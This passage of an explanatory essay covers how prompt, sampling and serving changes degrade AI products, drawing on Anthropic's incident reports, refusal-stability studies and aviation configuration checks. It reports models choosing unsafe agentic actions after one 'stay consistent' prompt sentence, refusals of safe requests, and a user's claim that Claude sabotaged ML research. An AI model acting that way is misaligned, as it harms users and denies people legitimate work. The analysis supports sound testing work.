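Anthropic's workaround still had a use, unlike the Centaur's roll filter and Grok's retired instructions. The engineers had a sensible reason to remove it but were wrong about what it did, so the case is a caution against deleting something just because it looks unnecessary.

The bug was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate top-k with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to 32-bit numbers, which made serving slightly less efficient. It warned that the fix might slightly change which words fell near the top-p limit, so a user's existing top-p value could have a different effect and some users might want to adjust it.

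### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting. The company said the tests weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

A rare fault also hardly changes an average score. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of benchmark questions correctly, but only 40 percent when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the score drops by about a third of a point, while chance alone typically shifts the score on a 1,000-question benchmark by more than a point. If 16 percent were misrouted, the score would drop by 6.4 points, which would be easy to see, but only if the test questions went through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic promised afterward to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests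 it had not been doing so.

The users' reports were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in load balancing. Privacy rules, which most users would probably want to keep, also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, making the bad answers harder to examine.

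Anthropic ran evaluations in production, developed more sensitive ones, added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment and started work on better debugging tools. Willison welcomed the detail in the account but thought the company's reputation for serving its models reliably had suffered.

Anthropic also denied ever reducing quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load", and its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), contains a similar denial. Outsiders can't verify this, though nothing in the technical account contradicts it. The denial covers only deliberate reductions, and a change in how the servers shared their load accidentally made many answers worse.

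### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Users complained about Claude Code for about six weeks in the spring of 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, attributes the problems to three separate changes to the product.

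The first was a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much working-out the model does before it answers. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the screen seemed to freeze. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and on April 7 it reversed the change.

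The engineers intended the value to be medium, and the software applied it correctly. They misjudged what users would prefer, and no check of the value could have found that mistake. Users also had trouble telling what had changed. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had introduced "adaptive thinking" in early February, which let the model set its own amount of reasoning for each task. The amount of reasoning could therefore have changed for two reasons within about a month.

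In the same account, Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is defensible if "models" means the weights and the API, neither of which changed. But the company knowingly accepted somewhat lower quality in the product in exchange for speed, and it explained its reasons to users inside the tool.

The second change was meant to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw the model forget things, repeat itself and make odd decisions. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff, and it lasted from March 26 to April 10. It appeared only in sessions that had sat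 idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce.

The third change was a line in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so engineers told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. They tested the line for several weeks, found no decline and released it on April 16. During the investigation, they ran a broader set of evaluations while removing the prompt's lines one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

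Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give its margin of error. On a test with 500 tasks and a score near 80 percent, chance could easily produce a 3-point difference between two runs. The drop is more convincing because it appeared in two models, but the evidence comes from only one evaluation out of several. Reverting the line took little effort, so Anthropic had no reason to wait for proof.

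The brevity line is a harder case than the Grok prompts that employees changed without approval, because Anthropic's engineers had a good reason for the line and tested it for weeks. Their first set of tests was too narrow to show its effect on programming. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It also planned slower rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence, and wanted more of its staff to use the exact public version.

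### Temperature and accuracy

Controlled experiments have not identified one temperature that makes models most accurate in general. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Renze and Guven gave multiple-choice problems to nine models at temperatures from 0 to 1.6 and found no statistically significant difference in performance between 0 and 1. The 2026 paper objects that they tested no models with extended reasoning and averaged over five ways of wording the prompt, which could have hidden temperature effects in some of them.

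Some later tests of reasoning models also found that temperature had little effect. *Artificial Phantasia* reports no significant difference in Gemini 3 Pro's performance on a mental imagery test at temperatures of 0.1, 0.55 and 1.0, and *HalluHard* reports very little effect on how often models invented facts. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* concludes that temperature only slightly affected three models' performance. Most differences in individual categories were under 10 percentage points, but one was 27.1, so this conclusion fits the overall pattern better than it fits every task.

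Temperature does affect some other models. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), ministral-3 solved 54 percent of the problems at temperature 0 and 42 percent at temperature 1, while the results for two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned at greater length.

Temperature can also affect whether a model finishes its answer. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B after compressing its weights to about two bits each. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 60.6 to 65.0 percent and cut the share of answers with repeating loops from 28.8 to 18.0 percent. At temperature 0, a model makes no random choices that could break it out of a loop. The same compression damaged the smaller Qwen3-8B much more, and its accuracy stayed at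 16 to 17 percent at both temperatures.

The largest experiment, reported in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 open-weight models. Roig generated documents from a database of made-up facts, so that a program could score every answer exactly, and ran each setup eight times at four temperatures. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60 percent of cases. But most models invented fewer facts at higher temperatures, and endless output was up to 48 times as common at 0 as at 1. An operator who chose 0 for accuracy could therefore do worse on the measure that mattered most to users.

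Roig also compared hardware and found almost no effect. At temperature 0, seven models' accuracy differed by 0.24 to 0.94 percentage points between Nvidia and AMD chips, less than the effect of changing the temperature on one machine.

DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception on one set of documents. On the AMD servers it invented answers at the same rate, 14.38 percent, at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. On the Nvidia servers the rate rose from 6.35 to 8.43 percent. Roig suspects that the serving software caused the difference, because the two sets of servers ran versions about two months apart, but hasn't confirmed it. The AMD rates would be identical if the temperature setting was not reaching the model, but that alone wouldn't explain why they were so much higher than the Nvidia rates.

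### Rounding and repeatability

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it involves no random choice. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result.

BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between, so the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order of addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. The number of chips, their type and the batch size can change the order of addition.

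Such tiny differences matter when two words are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. Each run chose its most probable word, and the answers diverged from there.

The researchers ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two types of Nvidia chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on 30 competition mathematics problems. With the 16-bit format BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, or about three problems. On a benchmark of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. When the researchers used 32-bit numbers, the variation was zero on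 the 30 problems and close to zero elsewhere.

Full 32-bit calculation roughly doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which was nearly as repeatable and used 34 percent less memory than full 32-bit. Averaging 64 random samples per problem also helped, reducing the variation between setups to less than one percentage point. With this averaging, the DeepSeek model's results varied more between setups with 32-bit numbers than with BF16, probably because the benchmark was so small. The researchers didn't test very large models.

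These results are compatible with Roig's finding that hardware makes little difference. Rounding changes many individual answers, but some get better and others worse, so an average over many questions and repeated runs can stay almost the same. Rounding matters much more when someone compares two models on 30 problems or tries to reproduce one particular bad answer.

Repeatability is also limited as evidence of correctness because, as *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) puts it, "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong". Getting the same answer twice, like passing a bit-by-bit comparison, shows only that two things match.

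### Refusals

Safety testers often ask a model each harmful question once and record whether it refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how reliable a single response is. Larsen gave four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds (starting points for the random choices) at each. Another model labeled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

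On average, 7.8 percent of requests received different labels across the five runs at temperature 0, compared with 19.4 percent at 1.0. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority of the five runs 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3 percent at 1.0. A safety test at temperature 0 therefore makes a product that runs at 1.0 look more consistent than it is.

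The judge sometimes gave different labels to identical answers, which accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0. In the Llama results, requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than most others, probably because the model's training was less clear about when to refuse them. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0 percent, so less consistent answers were not less safe on average. Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature may have been less coherent.

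Batch size has a much smaller effect. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, first compared three small models' answers under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring made refusals look especially weak, with labels changing in 0.51 percent of cases on safety questions and 0.14 percent on ordinary questions. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found only 17 real ones. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring had misread. The corrected rate was about 0.16 percent.

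The apparent weakness also disappeared in a larger test with 15 models. Safety answers changed about as often as ordinary ones, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The rate of change ranged from zero to 2.39 percent across models, and those whose wording varied most between batches also switched most often between complying and refusing.

Kadadekar then took 55 cases whose label had seemed to change in the first experiment and reran them at temperature 0. The standard serving software reproduced 22 of the changes, while a version that does the calculation the same way for every batch size reproduced none. These cases were already known to be sensitive, so the result identifies the cause but doesn't show how common it is.

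A separate experiment tested whether it matters whose requests share a batch. It found no overall effect, but it could detect only differences of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and it confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1 percent of cases. Of the 31 changes it recorded, 28 were toward less safe answers. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and serving software that users will get, but doesn't advise operators to stop batching requests.

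## Whether the Shuttle's checks can be applied to prompts and settings

Repeating every test after each edit to a prompt or setting would be slow and expensive, so developers would like to check only the edit. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, allows this for parameter data items. A manufacturer can change one without verifying the code again if the earlier tests of the code covered much more than one set of data.

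*DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes in the standard, describes the conditions:

- Written requirements define the structure of the data file, the attributes of its entries and, where applicable, their values.
- The manufacturer has shown that the code can handle values within those limits.
- The manufacturer has also shown that the code withstands a file with an invalid structure or invalid attributes.

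Someone must still check each new file's values and, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, make sure the file contains nothing the requirements don't define. For the two most critical classes of software, someone independent must also confirm that the checking covered every element.

In the earlier notation, the code tests support a claim about F(c, d, x) for every d in a defined set. The manufacturer then only has to show that a new d is in the set and is the data intended for this aircraft.

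### Numeric settings

Sampling settings come close to meeting these conditions. If a service allows temperatures from 0 to 2 and top-p values up to 1, a developer could test 21 temperatures, 0.1 apart, with 20 top-p values, 0.05 apart. Asking 1,000 questions at each of the 420 combinations would produce 420,000 answers. A test of this size is practical, since Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) analyzed more than 2.4 million responses in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*.

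The developer could reasonably infer how the model behaves between the tested temperatures. Above zero, each word's probability changes smoothly with temperature, so the model is unlikely to behave very differently on average at 0.75 than at 0.7 or 0.8. The probabilities change less smoothly with top-p, because a small change can admit or exclude a word. Temperature 0 needs its own test because the software switches to greedy decoding.

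In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested three temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and two top-p values on four models and two benchmarks. None of these settings changed accuracy significantly. Other models and tasks have shown larger effects, so a developer would still need to test these settings on its own product.

The results would apply only to the weights, system prompt and serving software used in the test. A new system prompt could change how the model responds to temperature, so strictly the developer would have to run the grid again. The software would also have to reject invalid values, such as a temperature of 10 or the word "high", and pass valid ones on unchanged. Agno's code failed to pass on a valid value when it treated 0 as a blank.

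### Free text has no range

A system prompt doesn't fit the conditions nearly as well. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

The bigger difficulty is that text has no equivalent of the values between 0.7 and 0.8. "Answer questions about medicines" and "Answer no questions about medicines" differ by one word and have opposite meanings. Good results with two similar prompts are therefore weak evidence that a third resembling both will work. An operator can limit a prompt's length and require certain headings, but these rules don't limit its effect on the model. A model will also usually answer even if its instructions contradict each other, so the operator can't count on an error message.

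Operators can recover something like a range by limiting what their staff can change. Suppose a prompt is a fixed text with four blanks, and each blank has five approved sentences. The operator can test all 625 possible prompts. Blanks for a shop's name or opening hours can't have a complete list of options, but the operator could test samples, much as aviation certifiers see engine software run with a few of its many possible calibration tables. Any other new sentence would require a test of the whole system.

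### What a few words can change

*History Anchors* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding one sentence to the system prompt greatly increased how often some models chose unsafe actions. Models had to choose one of four actions in each of 100 scenarios, after a history that already contained three harmful steps. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. When the researchers added a sentence asking the models to stay consistent with the earlier behavior, these four chose unsafe actions 91 to 98 percent of the time.

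A reviewer could easily approve a request for consistency. The request caused harm here because the history was bad, so a test with ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem. A harmless prompt doesn't guarantee safe behavior either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose unsafe actions 76 percent of the time with the neutral prompt, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 48 percent. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so the rates don't predict how often ordinary users would see unsafe behavior.

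Models also differ in how much their safety depends on the prompt. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports tests of six models as agents, which act by calling software tools. The system prompt encouraged tool use, stressed safety or did neither. GPT-5.2's rate of safe tool calls ranged from 16 to 73 percent across these prompts, while Claude's ranged from 74 to 95 percent. The paper attributes Claude's steadier results largely to its training. An operator using a model like GPT-5.2 would have more reason to treat the prompt as safety-critical.

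A safer-looking result can be misleading, however. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones from its general readiness to refuse. They used two measures from signal detection theory:

discriminability = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Higher discriminability means the model better separates unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower criterion means it refuses more readily.

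Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, including ones that stressed refusing, answering or asking for clarification. After allowing for the other factors, the kind of prompt explained about 29 percent of the variation in the criterion but only 8 percent of that in discriminability. All 13 models refused more readily with prompts that stressed refusing (average criterion 0.302) than with prompts that stressed answering (0.553).

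If discriminability stays at 2.4, close to the averages in the study, switching from an answering prompt to a refusing prompt raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74 to 82 percent and refusals of safe requests from about 4 to 7 percent. A developer who tested the new prompt only on unsafe requests would see an improvement and miss the added refusals of safe requests. The evidence is stronger for the ten open-weight models, because the three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each under a given prompt.

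Instructions about style deserve as much testing as instructions about safety. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compares how different instructions affect the internal calculations of 17 models. Instructions about persona and format changed these calculations deeply, while safety instructions barely did. Safety instructions can still change behavior, as the experiment with tool calls showed, perhaps because a small internal change is enough when a model is close to refusing. But it would be a mistake to skip testing an edit because it is filed under "Formatting", where xAI had put two of the lines it later blamed for Grok's posts.

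The tests often depend on a prompt too, because developers use another model to judge the answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent across 12 versions of a judge's instructions. Much of the variation came from rewording alone. A developer comparing two system prompts must therefore use the same judge and instructions for both, and the absolute rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge and instructions produced it.

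### The 2026 tests of voting information

Testers also have to use the configuration that people will use. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in November that chatbots were giving wrong information about voting just before the US midterm elections. Part of the evidence came from a test of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

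Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. They judged that 5.9 percent of the answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

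Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface developers use to connect their own software to a model. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had separately checked Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's article.

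This exchange doesn't settle the question. Anthropic said that safeguards may have been missing, but it didn't say they would have corrected the answers. The safeguards would have had to prevent about 70 percent of Claude's errors for it to match ChatGPT. The nonprofit's term "comparable" is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of answers. If it had compared 100 answers from each source, with about a third of them wrong, chance alone would produce a difference of 13 percentage points or more about one time in twenty.

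Anthropic had run its own test earlier in the year, using more than 600 prompts about the midterms. It found that Opus 4.7 searched the web in response to 92 percent of them and Sonnet 4.6 in response to 95 percent, and concluded that users were consistently getting up-to-date information. But a search doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the test didn't check whether the answers were correct.

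Another test, like the nonprofit's, reached ChatGPT's and Claude's models through APIs. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting in ten states. GPT-5.5 answered 89 percent of the English questions accurately and completely, compared with 64 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that APIs may lack the consumer products' system prompts, filters and election safeguards. Both tests ranked ChatGPT and Claude in the same order, but using APIs could have distorted Claude's results in both.

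The same dispute arose in 2024 after a similar test of Llama 2. A Meta representative told Proof News, for *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, that the public would use a different product, Meta AI, and that Meta AI had referred most of the same questions to official sources.

### Products and APIs compared directly

Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the two routes. From March to May 2026, they sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the ordinary website. They used new accounts, turned off memory and other personal features, and sent both copies of each question within seconds of each other.

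On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website, and repeated answers agreed more often. All seven systems did better through the API overall, though not on every benchmark. The largest gap, 28.4 points, was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy, or agreeing with users too readily. The rankings also changed. On one test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but lost to it on the website.

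The researchers then tried to reproduce the websites' results through the API by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly. The average size of the gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each difference and cover only five systems.) The prompts did make the API's answers less consistent, closer to the websites' level. Wang and colleagues note that the circulated prompts could have been incomplete or outdated, and that the companies may have run different versions of a model on the website and the API.

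Testing through the API could make a product look better or worse than it is. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through the API. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was much smaller, and the chat interface did slightly worse. Anthropic's objection to the voting test was therefore reasonable in principle, but a test on the website would not necessarily have favored Claude. Similarly, the laboratory that tested the Titan's software used the wrong set of constants, so it tested a different configuration from the one that flew.

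### Applying the checks one by one

Most of the Shuttle's controls have a workable counterpart, and AI operators have two further options that NASA lacked once a mission was flying.

| Check | Version for prompts and settings | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One person is responsible for each instruction or setting | The owner may misjudge its effect |
| Independent rebuild | A second program assembles the prompt from the approved sources | The sources may be wrong |
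| Final comparison | Software compares what reaches the model with the approved copy | The approved copy may be wrong |
| As-flown test | Testers use the complete product | The tests may omit the important case |
| Staged release | A small share of users gets the change first | Rare or unreported harm may go unseen |
| Rollback | The operator restores the previous version | Users may already have suffered harm |

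An owner would be especially useful for old instructions. If someone had needed to renew each line every few months, xAI might have deleted Grok's retired instructions before a code update restored them. The record should also state what each line is for. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts from community collections, recommends keeping every version and using software to find outdated references and contradictory instructions. Most of the text in those prompts dealt with tools, formatting and other operating details, which go out of date when the product changes.

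Rebuilding a prompt independently is much easier than rebuilding a Shuttle load. Another team could write a second program that assembles the text from approved sources, then compare its output with the first program's. Both programs would need the same sample date, user name and search results, since these differ between requests. This comparison would probably have exposed the eleven extra lines in Grok's prompt, if the second program didn't share the faulty code.

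The Forum for Aeronautical Software describes a related choice for aircraft data, in which a manufacturer must either verify the finished file or formally qualify the tool that filled it in. Operators of AI systems could likewise either check the assembled prompt, which is probably less work, or test the software that assembles it to a much higher standard.

The final comparison could be stronger than the Shuttle's. NASA's contractors made their last one five days before launch, whereas a server could compare the fixed parts of a prompt with the approved copy on every request. It should check the prompt and settings as the model receives them, because software might change a value after an earlier check. This check can't cover text from users or web pages, which nobody can approve in advance.

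### Testing the complete product

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests, covering important cases and past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt template or the method of finding documents changes. The developer compares the results with earlier ones and either accepts the change or rolls it back. Answers may be worded differently as long as they contain no new factual errors, weaker refusals or other specified faults.

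Comparing answers one at a time would produce many false alarms. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request 90 percent of the time, both before and after an edit. A single run from before the edit will disagree with a single run from after it 18 percent of the time, so about 90 of 500 such tests would show a change even though the refusal rate had stayed the same. *CASPER* (2026) therefore follows an earlier proposal to judge related cases in groups. In a group of 50, the model would normally refuse about 45 requests, and a drop to 35 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

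Developers should also run the tests when they haven't changed anything themselves. In a small trial described in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. Random variation could explain a single failure just as well, and only repeated tests would show which explanation was right.

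Some faults are too rare for ordinary testing to find. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that changing only a model's numerical precision can alter its safety behavior, but the affected inputs are extremely hard to find by chance. Its tool, PrecisionDiff, searches for inputs on which two versions disagree. A similar search could find inputs on which a model behaves differently under an old system prompt and a new one, and testing could concentrate on those.

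### Releasing and withdrawing a change

The Shuttle had no equivalent of a staged release, because every launch put a whole crew at risk. An AI operator can give a new prompt to 1 percent of users before releasing it to everyone. However, if the prompt causes serious harm in one reply out of 10,000, a trial with 5,000 replies has about a 61 percent chance of including no such case. A staged release is good at catching common faults and limits the damage from rare ones, but a trial without serious harm is weak evidence that the prompt is safe.

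Rollback also needs preparation. If the operator has replaced the model since last using the old prompt, restoring that prompt creates an untested combination. The operator should keep a complete earlier configuration that still works, including the weights and serving software where possible, and test it from time to time.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic has described its controls on prompt changes in more detail than xAI has, including the evaluations it promised to run for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Neither company mentions an independent rebuild or an automatic comparison of every prompt with an approved copy in its account of its failures.

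Anthropic also publishes dated system prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* found no comparable archive from any other company in the collections it examined. But for five releases, the prompts that users claimed to have extracted were five to eight times as long as the published ones, and much more of their text dealt with tools. The extracted prompts may contain errors, and the published ones may deliberately leave out parts of the product. Either way, an outsider can't treat the archive as a complete record of what the model receives.

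During the dispute over voting information, Anthropic said it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude's website to improve responses to requests for voting advice. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Bot Mutiny's summary gives no test results for either change.

Users often can't tell whether a company has changed the model or something around it. In November 2026, the software developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude of sabotaging machine learning research. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that the company doesn't "degrade answers about AI research at serving time". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had limited some skills in this area while training its Fable 5.2 model. If that is right, checking the prompt and settings would not have found the cause. Schirano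 could see only the answers, which might look the same whether the limits came from training or from an instruction.

### Whether the law treats a prompt edit as a change

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. This wording refers to the model, so an ordinary prompt edit probably doesn't trigger a new report. It is less clear whether a prompt that gave a model dangerous new abilities would.

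The law also targets much larger harms than a wrong voting date. It defines catastrophic risk as involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year, according to the National Law Review. They could use it to commit to new tests after important prompt changes. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

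Another law firm, Steptoe, considers the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models the closest existing legislation. These requirements, and the EU's code of practice for meeting them, are also organized mainly around the model and its risks. A prompt edit would presumably require a new assessment only if it materially changed those risks.

Aviation treats changes to data more strictly. In one example from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a change to a data file that was part of the original certification requires an analysis of its impact, new verification and recertification. For files that manufacturers fill in later, such as calibration tables, the certifiers review the planned process for creating and checking them. The second approach would suit AI better, because a regulator couldn't approve every edit to every prompt but could require an approved procedure for editing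 and inspect the records.

AI rules may develop in this direction as regulators gain experience. EASA once had separate guidance on configuration files in aircraft software, and removed it when DO-178C covered the subject.

### Does a quick reversal justify lighter checks?

An operator can withdraw a bad prompt in minutes, whereas nobody could call back the Titan after liftoff, which is a good reason not to copy the Shuttle's schedule. Slow approval also leaves users with a known fault while engineers test the correction. If Anthropic had needed several more weeks to approve its new instructions on voting advice, the election might have been over before they took effect.

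For many edits, careful monitoring may therefore do more good than another round of tests. Real users ask questions that testers don't think of, and the operator can learn from them if it notices problems quickly. The number of bad replies is roughly

bad replies = replies per hour × share that are bad × hours until withdrawal

If a system sends 10,000 replies an hour and a faulty prompt makes 1 percent of them bad, withdrawing the prompt after six minutes limits the bad replies to 10. After 16 hours, about as long as Grok's bot kept running in July 2025, there would be 1,600. Anthropic took 15 days to fix the bug that repeatedly cleared Claude Code's reasoning, which at this rate would mean 36,000 bad replies. Withdrawing a change takes minutes, but people may need days to notice the fault, find its cause and decide what to do.

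Restoring the old prompt quickly also won't undo immediate harm, such as when an agent deletes a company's only copy of a file or sends money to the wrong person. The operator needs to test such actions beforehand or put a separate barrier in front of them, such as asking a person to confirm.

Harm that goes unnoticed is harder still. In the nonprofit's test, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who believed such an answer might not learn of the mistake until it was too late to register. Until then, they would have no reason to complain, and the operator's monitoring might show a satisfied user.

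Reading random samples of conversations would not help much in finding errors on a rare subject. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51 percent of US conversations on Claude's website concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. Someone who read 10,000 random conversations would expect to find about 51 on elections and one asking for voting advice. The reader would also have to know the right answers to spot the errors.

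Operators can deal with this by regularly testing the live product with questions whose answers they know. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI affects politics. Outside monitors can also check subjects that a company has overlooked. Such monitoring tests the product only after release, but an operator that has the questions ready could also run them beforehand.

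The amount of testing should therefore depend on how serious and how visible the harm would be, not just on how easily the operator can withdraw the change. DO-178C grades its requirements similarly, and a manufacturer may let users modify data freely only if this has no adverse effect on safety, the aircraft's operational capabilities or the crew's workload, among other things. By the same rule, a company could let its staff edit a chatbot's greeting without review, but not the instruction on when an agent should ask before deleting files.

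Some edits are difficult to classify this way. The sentence about staying consistent with earlier behavior made four leading models choose unsafe actions almost every time, though it sounds as harmless as a greeting. An operator could guard against this by running a short set of dangerous cases after every edit, even when the people making the edit think it affects only style.
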